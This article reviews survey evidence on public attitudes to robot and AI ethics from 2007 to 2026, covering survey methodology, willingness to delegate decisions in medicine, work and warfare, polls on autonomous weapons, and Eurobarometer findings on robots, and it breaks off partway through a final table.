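# How public attitudes toward robot and AI ethics changed from 2007 to 2026

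## What surveys about robots and AI can and cannot show

Robot and AI ethics is about which work and decisions people should hand over to machines, what harm may follow, and who is responsible for it. Nearly all the evidence on public attitudes to these questions comes from surveys. Between 2007 and 2026, the technology went from factory arms and robot vacuum cleaners to chatbots, which answer in ordinary language, and then to agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. Pollsters, universities and governments ran surveys throughout this period, but they rarely asked the same people or used the same wording.

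An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. Researchers cannot observe it, so they infer it from people's answers. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) separates what people believe about AI from how they feel about it and how they act. Of the questions in the review's database of 189 public-opinion studies from 2014 to 2023, 88% were about beliefs and judgements, 4% about emotions and 7% about behaviour. Most of these questions would not show, for example, that a respondent who approves of AI in hospitals may still refuse it in her own care.

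Some people have no view until a pollster asks for one. Only 11% of the questions in the database offered a "don't know" option, so uninformed respondents had to guess or skip the rest. Guessing is fairly common. In a 2022 Ipsos poll described by Dreksler and colleagues, 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about a politician who did not exist.

### Who answers

Most of the evidence on change comes from repeated cross-sections, in which researchers ask a new sample the same question each time. This design shows whether overall opinion changed, but not which people changed their minds. If one person in ten became worried about AI during a year and another one in ten stopped worrying, the percentage who were worried would stay the same. Only a panel survey, in which researchers question the same people again, can detect these individual changes, which matter for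 judging how firmly people hold their views.

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, keeps a standing pool of recruited adults called the American Trends Panel and draws a sample from it for each survey. Some people may therefore answer the same question in several years. But Pew's published trend on AI gives only the total for each year, so despite the word "Panel" in the pool's name, readers have to treat the trend as a repeated cross-section.

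Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Pew recruits its pool of respondents through probability sampling, which gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. It mails invitations to randomly chosen households on the Postal Service's address list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. Interviewers reached 126 of the 3,488 by telephone. Including them matters in a survey about AI, because people who do not answer surveys online may well view computers differently from those who do.

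Pew selects people at random, but few of them end up answering. About 12% of those invited answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those then asked to join the panel agreed, 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the members sampled completed the questionnaire. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of about 3%. Pew corrects for the losses by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on age, education, party and other traits. The results can still be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't in ways these traits don't capture.

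An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, often for a small payment. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used a typical one. The company picked respondents from its volunteer panel to resemble adult US citizens and weighted them by age, race, education, past vote and other characteristics. The errors of such a sample are harder to estimate because nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included.

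In 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults in three probability panels and three opt-in samples, which are made up of volunteers. It compared their answers with 28 figures from official sources, such as election counts and large government surveys. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that the probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who click "yes" to almost anything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents said yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. The opt-in samples were more accurate on turnout in the 2020 election, which all three probability panels overstated by 8 or 9 points, a sign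 that those panels include too many civic-minded people.

Research on AI attitudes relies heavily on non-probability samples, the weaker kind. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the surveys in their database used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. Repeated opt-in surveys can still show the direction of change if the same sorts of volunteers keep taking part, because their bias then stays roughly constant and cancels out when years are compared. This is hard to check from the published percentages.

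### From robots to AI

No single survey question was asked throughout the period from 2007 to 2026. The European Union's Eurobarometer survey asked about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017. A German project surveyed a thousand people a month about AI between 2020 and 2024. One British government tracker covered 2019 to 2022 and another 2021 to 2023, and Pew first asked its question on concern and excitement in 2021. Any history of the whole period has to combine surveys like these, even though they cover different subjects.

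Before about 2017, surveys usually asked about robots and gave respondents a friendly description of them. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel reproduce the description given to all Eurobarometer respondents: a machine that can assist humans in everyday tasks without constant guidance, for instance as a kind of co-worker on the factory floor, as a cleaner, or in search and rescue after disasters. Two of the three items in their measure of general attitude also presented robots as helpful. They asked respondents whether they agreed that robots are a good thing because they help people, and that robots are necessary because they can do jobs too hard or too dangerous for humans. Someone thinking of a rescue robot could agree with both statements without having any opinion on a machine that screens job applicants.

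By 2024 the description had changed greatly. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024), a Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 people, used an introduction that listed laptops, smartphones, driverless cars, drones, medical diagnosis, software that monitors and evaluates workers, and programs that compose emails and essays, with ChatGPT as the best-known example. The share of Europeans who saw a positive effect of the latest digital technologies on the economy was 62%, 13 points lower than in 2017. But the Commission notes that the 2017 question had no such introduction. Part of the fall may be a real loss of goodwill, and part may come from reminding people of software that monitors them at work. Comparing the two surveys cannot show how much of the fall each caused.

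To learn what people have in mind when they think of AI, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025, *From tools to thieves*) asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like". The answers ranged from tools, brains and libraries to friends, thieves and gods. When the researchers asked about use, they listed chatbots, an AI search tool and image generators. The respondents were volunteers from an online platform, matched to the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and education, but people who do paid tasks on a website probably know more about chatbots than most Americans do. Few people had used an AI agent by the time the survey ended, so people's ideas of AI have probably changed again since then.

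Some evidence suggests that changing the wording from "robots" to "AI" did little to distort survey results, at least early on. In a 2018 US survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked which applications used the technology, and the answers hardly varied whether the question said "AI", "robots" or both. But the experiment tested which applications people associate with each word, not whether they approve of AI or robots, and it came four years before ChatGPT. Opinions of robots worsened up to 2017, and concern about AI rose after 2021. These changes may be part of one trend, but no survey measured both on the same scale.

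### How the question shapes the answer

Even when surveys ask about the same thing, the form of the question can change the result a great deal. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five US surveys from that year, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used probability samples of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. Roser excludes opt-in polls and gives an example of how far off they can be. In one of them, a fifth of American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to its own panel.

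Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. Those two answers made up 89% of responses, which left at most 11% for any middle position. The negative share is nearly the same in both polls, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's. A journalist could therefore cite a sound survey to report either that very few Americans like AI or that a third do.

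The middle option cannot explain the whole gap, because Pew's question was about feelings and Quinnipiac's was about consequences. A person can expect good results from something that makes her uneasy. Gallup's survey also offered a middle answer and also had 9% on the positive side, which fits the idea that many mildly favourable people choose the middle when they can. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, and Roser rightly bases his conclusion on this pattern rather than on any one percentage. The comparison is strong evidence of American opinion in 2026 but weaker evidence of how it changed, because he gives an earlier result for only one of the five surveys.

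A change in question wording complicates comparisons between Pew's 2021 reading and its later ones. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) prints the full series, in which the more-concerned share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, with a footnote on the 2021 figure. The 2021 question opened with a definition of programs that "learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and then referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". From 2022, Pew wrote simply "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) still includes the definition, but places it earlier, before a question on how much people had heard about AI.

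Concern was 37% before the wording changed and 38% after, so there was no visible jump, although a wording effect and a real shift in opinion could have cancelled each other out. The large rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the new wording was already in use, so a cautious reader can start the series in 2022 and lose very little.

### When a difference is larger than chance

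Two random samples from an unchanged population will almost never give identical percentages. The margin of error states how far chance alone is likely to push a result. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has an equal chance of selection, Dreksler and colleagues give the standard formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who gave an answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of people in the sample. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. This means that if pollsters drew many samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within the margin of the true figure. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is 3.1 percentage points.

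A comparison of two years needs a wider allowance, because chance disturbs both readings. The two sources of error add up under the root:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

When two surveys each sample 3,500 people and about half of each sample gives a particular answer, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/3,500 + 0.25/3,500), or about 0.012. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.023, so a difference must exceed roughly 2.3 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance at the 95% confidence level. Weighting increases this threshold because a sample in which some people count more than others carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. Pew Research Center reports a margin of error of 1.8 points for its 3,488 respondents in June 2026, while the simple formula gives 1.7. If both surveys have margins of 1.8 points, the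 threshold is about 2.5 points.

The yearly table in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) lists Pew's more-concerned share as 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The 2025 sample was larger, at 5,023 people according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and the news outlet Mahoning Matters reported its margin of error as 1.6 points. Combined with the 2026 margin of 1.8 points, this means a change must exceed about 2.4 points to be distinguished from sampling error. The two-point difference is therefore too small to show whether concern rose slightly or stayed the same. Pew publishes whole percentages, so the unrounded difference between the samples could be anywhere from one to three points. If many of the same panel members answered in both years, the comparison is somewhat more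 precise than the formula for separate samples implies.

By contrast, the rise from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. The 14-point change is six times the threshold for samples of 3,500, and the 2023 survey was larger still, with 11,201 respondents. Results for smaller groups need more caution. In the June 2026 survey, the margins of error were 2.7 points for men and 2.6 for women, so a gap between them had to reach almost 4 points to be distinguishable from chance. These margins don't account for misleading questions or unrepresentative samples, and surveying more people doesn't fix either problem.

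In very large samples, even small differences can be statistically significant. The Eurobarometer waves on robots each had more than 26,000 respondents, enough for a shift of less than one point to be significant. Gnambs and Appel therefore judged results by the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. They counted 0.20 as small and 0.30 as moderate, because deliberate attempts to change people's attitudes move them by about 0.22 on average and seldom by more than 0.33. The standard deviation was close to 2 points on their scale from 0 to 9, so a d of 0.20 is about 0.4 of a point. Men viewed robots more favourably than women, with a d of 0.21. If the answers follow a bell curve, this means that about 58 in every 100 men viewed robots more favourably than the average woman did, compared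 with 50 if there were no difference.

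## Which decisions people are willing to leave to machines

Delegation means letting a machine make a decision that a person would otherwise make. People can like a technology, or use it every day, without delegating decisions to it. A manager who asks a chatbot to summarise fifty job applications still chooses whom to hire. She delegates a decision if she lets the software reject applicants she has never read about.

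Fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, published in September 2026. Yet 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day.

### The 2007 survey on lethal robots

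*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) reports similar caution about robots that kill. Moshkina and Arkin ran the online survey at the Georgia Institute of Technology with money from the US Army Research Office. Arkin's laboratory was also designing an "artificial conscience", software meant to keep a military robot within the laws of war, and the survey was supposed to establish what people would accept from such a robot.

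Moshkina and Arkin asked their main questions about three kinds of fighter: a human soldier, a robot that serves as an extension of a soldier and is controlled by that soldier, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to use lethal force. Both robots do the same job, so any gap in acceptance between them shows how much is lost when the decision passes from a person to a machine.

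One set of questions covered six roles: crowd control, sentry duty, guarding prisoners, hostage rescue, reconnaissance and direct combat. Another covered whether it was acceptable for the soldier or robot to take human life within the laws of war, in open warfare and in covert operations, at home and abroad. The table gives the share of the general public who agreed or strongly agreed.

| What respondents judged | Human soldier | Robot as extension | Autonomous robot |
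|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six roles | 80% | 70% | 43% |
| Reconnaissance | 84% | 91% | 77% |
| Crowd control | 73% | 49% | 21% |
| Taking life, average of four situations | 64% | 49% | 25% |
| Taking life in covert operations at home | 56% | 36% | 15% |

Across the roles, acceptance fell 10 points when a remote-controlled robot replaced the soldier, and another 27 when the human controller was removed. Where the task was to take life, it fell 15 points and then another 24. For reconnaissance, however, respondents preferred a remote-controlled robot to a soldier, and 77% would have sent an autonomous one. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that acceptance falls where a robot might use force against people who are not fighting, which would explain the low figure for crowd control.

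The questions also told respondents to assume that the robot would follow the same rules as a soldier, so respondents who made that assumption could not object that it would commit war crimes. Even so, only a quarter of the public accepted the robot taking life.

These percentages are a poor guide to what the public at large thought in 2007. Moshkina and Arkin advertised the survey in a robotics society's newsletter, at robotics conferences, in online discussion groups and at Arkin's talks. They also emailed 268 state politicians in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 responded. *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel* mentioned the survey in articles. Of the 430 people who gave usable answers, 234 had done robotics research, and only 116 had no background in robotics, policymaking or the military. Those 116 are the "general public" in the table, and they all chose to take part. Even a random sample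 of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

Moshkina and Arkin's survey may leave out the people most disturbed by lethal robots. Of the 87 respondents whose answers were too incomplete to use, 43% stopped at the questions on roles and situations. Moshkina and Arkin attribute this to discomfort with the idea of lethal robots. If they are right, the survey overstates how many people accept such robots.

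The differences between the three cases are more reliable than the level measured for each one, because the same people judged all three. Respondents who see the cases side by side might exaggerate the contrast, so Moshkina and Arkin reversed the order for a random part of the sample. In a companion paper on the robotics researchers, they report that the order made no detectable difference to that group's answers.

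Among the public, 70% wanted to hold robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers, 28% to the same standards and 2% to lower ones. About two thirds agreed that a robot could refuse an unethical order from a human commander. Moshkina and Arkin conclude that respondents may have cared more about a robot's ethical behaviour than about keeping it under human control. The answers on taking life count against that reading, because if conduct mattered more than control, a robot that obeys the laws of war should have been nearly as acceptable without a controller as with one. A wish for more than one safeguard fits both results better, because a robot that can refuse an order may prevent a killing, while a robot that decides alone may initiate one.

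### Autonomous weapons in later polls

Polls on autonomous weapons acquired a legal purpose from 2013. That April, a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Part of its case rested on the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that appeals to the public conscience where no treaty covers a practice. If most people found such weapons repugnant, campaigners could argue that the weapons were already legally suspect. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2015) accepts that the clause gives the public a say, but warns that many polls on military drones are designed in ways that can bias the answers, for instance by asking only about particular applications.

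Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether the revulsion was as widespread as Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the campaign, had claimed. In *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), she used a YouGov sample of about 1,000 Americans, matched to the population. She found that 55% of respondents opposed the weapons, including 39% of all respondents who were strongly opposed, and nearly 20% were unsure.

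Carpenter's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) reports stronger opposition among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, with the strongest opposition among active-duty troops. In the Georgia Tech survey, by contrast, 44% of respondents with military experience accepted an autonomous robot that takes life, compared with 25% of the public. But about half of that survey's military group were also roboticists (27% of the 234 roboticists surveyed, or about 63 people). Carpenter's sample gives a better picture of military opinion, although a sample of a thousand adults contains few serving soldiers.

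The widest international evidence comes from three Ipsos polls. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of …* (2019) reports that 56% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons in January 2017 and 61% in December 2018. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) found 61% again among 20,505 adults questioned online between November 2020 and January 2021. Human Rights Watch and the campaign commissioned the later two polls, so the sponsors had an interest in the result.

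Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows while states continue to drag their feet* interpreted the rise from 56% in 2017 to 61% in 2018 as growing opposition. However, the 2017 poll covered 23 countries and the 2018 poll covered 26. Adding countries where opposition is higher can raise the average, so the five-point rise is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

The change from 2018 to 2021 is easier to interpret. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) describes the earlier survey as identical and says that it covered 26 of the same 28 countries. Average opposition hardly changed, but there was some movement within countries. Opposition fell from 60% to 53% in China, and rose from 52% to 55% in the United States and from 54% to 56% in Britain, according to Amnesty International's 2018 figures and Stop Killer Robots'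 2021 figures. The 2021 samples averaged about 730 people per country, so a change has to exceed roughly 5 points to stand out from chance, and of these three only the fall in China is large enough.

Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports another poll for the campaign, in which YouGov asked people in ten European countries in 2019 whether their government should work towards an international ban. The results cannot extend this series, because a person may oppose the weapons and still think a ban unworkable, or want a ban only because she expects other countries to obey it.

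American pollsters returned to autonomous weapons in 2025 and 2026. Gallup asked about developing them in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation. Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon because it wanted a promise that the military would not use its model Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). The dispute prompted Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) of 1,976 adults for a technology think tank. Morning Consult then polled 2,200 adults for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, followed in March and was the only one of the 2026 surveys with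 a probability sample.

| Date | Poll of Americans | What respondents judged | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Carpenter | Fully autonomous weapons | 55% |
| December 2018 | Ipsos | Lethal autonomous weapons | 52% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | Ipsos | Lethal autonomous weapons | 55% |
| 2025 | Gallup | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 48% |
| March 2026 | ARI | AI weapons deciding on their own to take a life | 57% |
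| March 2026 | Quinnipiac University | The military using AI to select targets | 51% |

Only the two Ipsos results come from the same question, so the table does not measure a trend. A large change in American opinion is still unlikely, because differences in wording would have had to offset it almost exactly. About half of Americans opposed these weapons a decade before most of them had heard of ChatGPT, and a similar share did in 2026. Quinnipiac's question is the mildest of the six, because a person might still approve the strike after AI has selected the target.

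Majorities are larger in polls about human control than in polls about the weapons themselves. In February 2026 Morning Consult found that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In the March poll for ARI, 73% said military policy should require a human operator's approval. Yet 29% of respondents in the same poll said AI weapons should be allowed to decide on their own when to take a life. That is 632 people, while only 276 rejected the approval rule, so more than half of those who would let the weapon decide alone did not oppose a rule that forbids it. Some had probably not thought about the matter, and some may agree with most statements a pollster puts to them. Such answers alone cannot account for so large a majority for human control, but they make its exact size unreliable.

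Poll results also change when pollsters offer a middle option. When Morning Consult let people separate research from use, 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted research without deployment, and 13% opposed even research. Many people who oppose the weapons in polls apparently still support research on them.

### When support for the weapons rises

All these polls asked about weapons in general, without describing what a country would gain from them. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, argued that such questions exaggerate how fixed the opposition is. In his experiments, American respondents read about different circumstances before giving their view. Support rose when the weapons would protect US troops or when other countries or armed groups were developing them. In the earlier Georgia Tech survey,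 75% of members of the public saw saving soldiers' lives as a significant benefit of military robots.

Horowitz had repeated a version of Carpenter's question and then added to it. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), denying that the result overturned her finding. Horowitz's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) called her survey path-breaking but defended the experiments. The two sets of results are compatible, because Carpenter measured what people think without being given a reason to want the weapons, and Horowitz measured what they think once they accept that the weapons would save American lives. Whether the weapons would do so is part of the political dispute, and an experiment that states it as true removes the opponents' main chance to answer.

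Later polls have found the same sensitivity. In a Gallup poll, 39% supported developing autonomous weapons, but 53% did if other countries developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that US defence officials describe the competition with China in these terms. On the first question, 13% took neither side, so part of the 14-point rise may come from people who had no opinion until Gallup mentioned other countries.

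Anderson, Shaw and Classen's *National Defense Survey* (2025), a yearly poll for the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, asks more broadly about AI in US military systems. Liberty Nation's *Five Take Aways from the Reagan National Defense Survey* reports that 27% of respondents thought using more AI in these systems was a good idea, up from 20% in 2023. The figure rose to 38% after respondents heard that experts expected a strategic advantage. The increase since 2023 is one of the few signs of growing acceptance. But military AI includes logistics and translation, so a person can favour more of it and still want a human to decide when to fire.

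People's stated reasons for opposing the weapons suggest firmer opposition than these results do. Human Rights Watch reports that in the 2021 Ipsos poll, two thirds of opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, while 53% said that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% feared technical failures. Taken literally, the moral objection would apply however much the technology improved, but respondents chose their reasons from a list the pollsters supplied, and it is easy to endorse a principle on a list. A later survey experiment on a large American sample found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed that the weapons made more errors than human-operated systems. It found only limited evidence that worries about human dignity drove opposition.

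### Medicine, work and moral judgement

War might be a special case, since many people dislike killing, whoever decides on it. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray looked for a wider aversion in the nine studies of *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). Participants disliked leaving moral decisions to machines in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray traced the aversion to mind perception, the extent to which people ascribe thinking and feeling to a being or machine. Participants thought that machines could neither fully think nor fully feel, and therefore should not make such decisions.

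The Georgia Tech answers fit this explanation, because respondents wanted a military robot to have some of the feelings that restrain a person. In 2007, 65% of the public agreed that sympathy could make such a robot behave more ethically, 54% said so of guilt, and only 6% said so of anger.

Bigman and Gray also tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice and by describing it as more capable of feeling or more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to remove. The experiment on weapon errors challenges part of their account because it suggests that people may object more to a machine's expected mistakes than to its lack of feeling. But the two explanations are hard to separate, since someone who thinks a machine cannot understand a situation will also expect it to make mistakes.

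People still seem reluctant to leave ethical decisions to machines, even though chatbots can now discuss ethics fluently. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 73% of American adult citizens did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. YouGov did not specify which decisions it meant, so respondents could have been thinking of anything from a parole hearing to a quarrel with a friend.

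Healthcare is a more concrete test because people can imagine themselves as the patient. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls*). Pew did not specify whether a doctor would check the result, so the 60% includes people who would object to any use of AI and those who would object only to its unsupervised use.

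Pew asked respondents whether they would accept AI doing each of eight tasks on its own, only with a final human review, or not at all. For translating between patients and staff, 26% would let AI work alone, 52% wanted a human review and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, 5% would let AI decide alone and 46% wanted no AI involvement. Few respondents supported AI diagnosis without review, but about half or more would let AI analyse scans and lab tests if a human checked the work.

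Yam and colleagues attribute the pattern to what is at stake for the patient, but this cannot fully explain why insurance claims came last of the eight tasks, behind diagnosis, where a mistake can kill. An insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so respondents may have suspected that its software would favor the insurer. People may also object most strongly to a machine deciding what someone is entitled to. The tasks they gave up most readily, translation in 2026 and reconnaissance in 2007, both supply information that someone else then acts on.

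Attitudes toward AI also vary with income and education. For prescription refills, 86% of upper-income Americans were open to AI, compared with 59% of lower-income Americans. Similarly, 55% of upper-income adults thought AI would improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults.

Pew also asked about patients' health in 2022, so this is one of the few healthcare questions on which change can be measured. The overall result stayed almost the same, with 37% expecting better health in 2026 and 36% worse, but younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who expected worse health rose from 29% to 45%. Among those 65 and over, the share who expected better health rose by 8 points to 42%.

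If people resisted machines only because they expected mistakes, proof of accuracy should win them over. Quinnipiac University tested this in March 2026 by asking people whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose the human alone and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interpreted the result as distrust. But wanting both is reasonable if a doctor might catch some of the AI's errors, and the question did not rule this out. The 14% who preferred the less accurate reader are a clearer case of aversion.

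People are also reluctant to let machines make decisions with little moral weight, such as scheduling shifts. In the same poll, 80% said they would refuse a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% said they would take one. Workers in such a job would lose a human supervisor to whom they could explain, for example, that a child is ill.

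In a Johns Hopkins survey in June 2026, over 70% of respondents wanted a right to deal with a human instead of an AI system. Such a right is probably easier to support than a ban, because people who are content with the machine could keep using it. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing, so the result does not show how many would wait an extra week, or pay a higher premium, to have a person decide their case.

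## How Europeans' view of robots worsened after 2012

Pollsters rarely repeated their questions on delegation, so the answers seldom show whether opinion changed. The Eurobarometer surveys on robots from March 2012, late 2014 and March 2017 provide better early evidence of change. Each time, interviewers read out the description of robots as helpers, then questioned people aged 15 and over face to face.

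The surveys measured whether people thought robots were good or bad overall and how comfortable they were with particular uses, such as a robot operating on them. The two answers can differ widely. In 2012, 70% of respondents had a positive view of robots (European Commission, 2012), but the same survey found them very uncomfortable with a robot looking after their children or elderly parents, or even walking the dog (Robohub, *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012*, 2012).

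According to the University of Würzburg, where the psychologist Markus Appel worked on these data, Europeans may like robots as an abstract idea but become more critical when contact with one seems near. But part of this difference may come from the general questions, which presented robots as helpful.

### The fall from 2012 to 2017

Gnambs and Appel combined the three surveys into a data set of 80,396 people in 27 countries. They left out Croatia, which joined the EU only in 2013. They measured general appraisal by adding up three answers, each scored from 0 to 3: the respondent's overall view of robots, how much they agreed that robots are good for society, and how much they agreed that robots are necessary for hard or dangerous jobs. The total runs from 0 to 9, with a midpoint of 4.5. Respondents also rated their comfort with each particular use of robots on a ten-step scale, which Gnambs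 and Appel numbered from 0 (totally uncomfortable) to 9 (totally comfortable). They had comparable figures on elderly care and driverless cars only from 2014.

| Average score, 0 to 9 | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General appraisal of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Having a robot assist you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Having a robot perform a medical operation on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
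| Robots as help and company for elderly and infirm people | – | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Europeans' general appraisal of robots fell by 0.41 of a point between 2012 and 2017, a standardised difference (d) of -0.21. This is equivalent to 41 in every 100 people lowering one of their three answers by one step while everyone else's answers stayed the same. The fall is as large as the gap between men and women in the same data, and just above the threshold of 0.20 that Gnambs and Appel set for a small effect. The average in 2017 was still well above the midpoint, so Europeans on the whole still viewed robots favourably, though somewhat less than in 2012.

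Comfort with a robot at work fell further, by 0.92 points (d = -0.30), and 0.83 points of that drop came after 2014. The average went from mild comfort to mild discomfort. By 2017, only about a third of respondents said they would be happy for a robot to assist them at work, according to Innovators Magazine. Even so, work remained the most acceptable of the four uses. As reproduced in *Finnish healthcare professionals' attitudes towards robots*, the question gave manufacturing as an example, so some office workers may have been judging a factory robot.

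The European average changed little between 2012 and 2014, but some countries changed much more. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) reports that the share comfortable with a robot at work fell by 19 points in Slovakia and 11 in Finland, but rose by 12 in Luxembourg and 8 in Austria. The share with a positive view of robots in general fell in every country except Malta, where it stayed the same.

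Comfort with robot surgery rose slightly over the five years (d = 0.09), as did comfort with driverless cars after 2014. Both changes fall below Gnambs and Appel's threshold for a small effect. But if respondents had become more pessimistic about all new technology, these scores should have fallen too.

Changes in who was surveyed cannot explain the decline either. When Gnambs and Appel adjusted for sex, age, education and employment, the fall in general appraisal was 0.44 points, slightly larger than the unadjusted fall. The adjusted fall was larger partly because later respondents had spent a little longer in education, and better-educated people tend to view robots more favourably.

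A change in the questionnaire is harder to rule out. Gnambs and Appel describe their items as questions about robots, but by 2017 the survey also covered AI. *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union* notes that the survey defined AI as systems that can sense, think and act like humans, and asked whether "robots and artificial intelligence" steal people's jobs. One of the three items used to measure general appraisal, the statement about being good for society, also covered both technologies. Gnambs and Appel checked that the three items were related to each other in much the same way across years and countries. That check can detect a change in one item relative to the others, but it could miss a change that lowered all three.

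Part of the fall after 2014 may therefore reflect opinions of AI. But general appraisal had already dropped by 0.19 points between 2012 and 2014, nearly half of the total fall, and the 2014 results concern robots alone. If respondents were simply reacting to the mention of AI in the new wording, it is also hard to explain why comfort fell so sharply for robots at work and not for robots in surgery.

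### Sweden and Denmark lost the most enthusiasm

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variance in general appraisal. In 2017 the standard deviation was 0.43 for national averages and 1.96 for individual answers, and squaring these to get variances gives a ratio of about 0.05. If answers follow a bell curve, two French people picked at random would differ by about 2.3 points on average, more than the gap of less than 1.9 between the average Dane and the average Greek. Within countries, three more years of education was associated with a difference of d = 0.19, almost as much as the whole five-year decline.

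The decline varied by country. General appraisal changed by d = -0.41 in Sweden and -0.28 in Denmark, but hardly at all in Italy (-0.07) or Portugal (0.02). Sweden and Denmark had started very high, with 88% of respondents positive in 2012, whereas 35% in Portugal had been negative. The decline in the two Nordic countries narrowed the gap with the rest of Europe, but in 2017 Danes still averaged 6.80 and Swedes 6.63, compared with 5.79 across the EU.

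Countries with unusually high averages in one survey often have lower ones in the next because chance raised the first one. This effect is too small to explain Sweden's fall of roughly 0.7 points, since a sample of a thousand people gives a country's average to within about 0.12 points.

### Robots and AI in the 2024 survey

The European Commission asked these questions again in April and May 2024 and published the results in February 2025. It compared the answers about robots and AI with those from March 2017, so the survey cannot show how attitudes changed during the seven years between, including any reaction to the release of ChatGPT. The table gives the published percentages for the whole series. Most of the 2017 figures are calculated from the changes that the Commission reports, so rounding could make them wrong by one percentage point.

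| Share of respondents | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a positive view | 70% | 64% | 61% | 62% |
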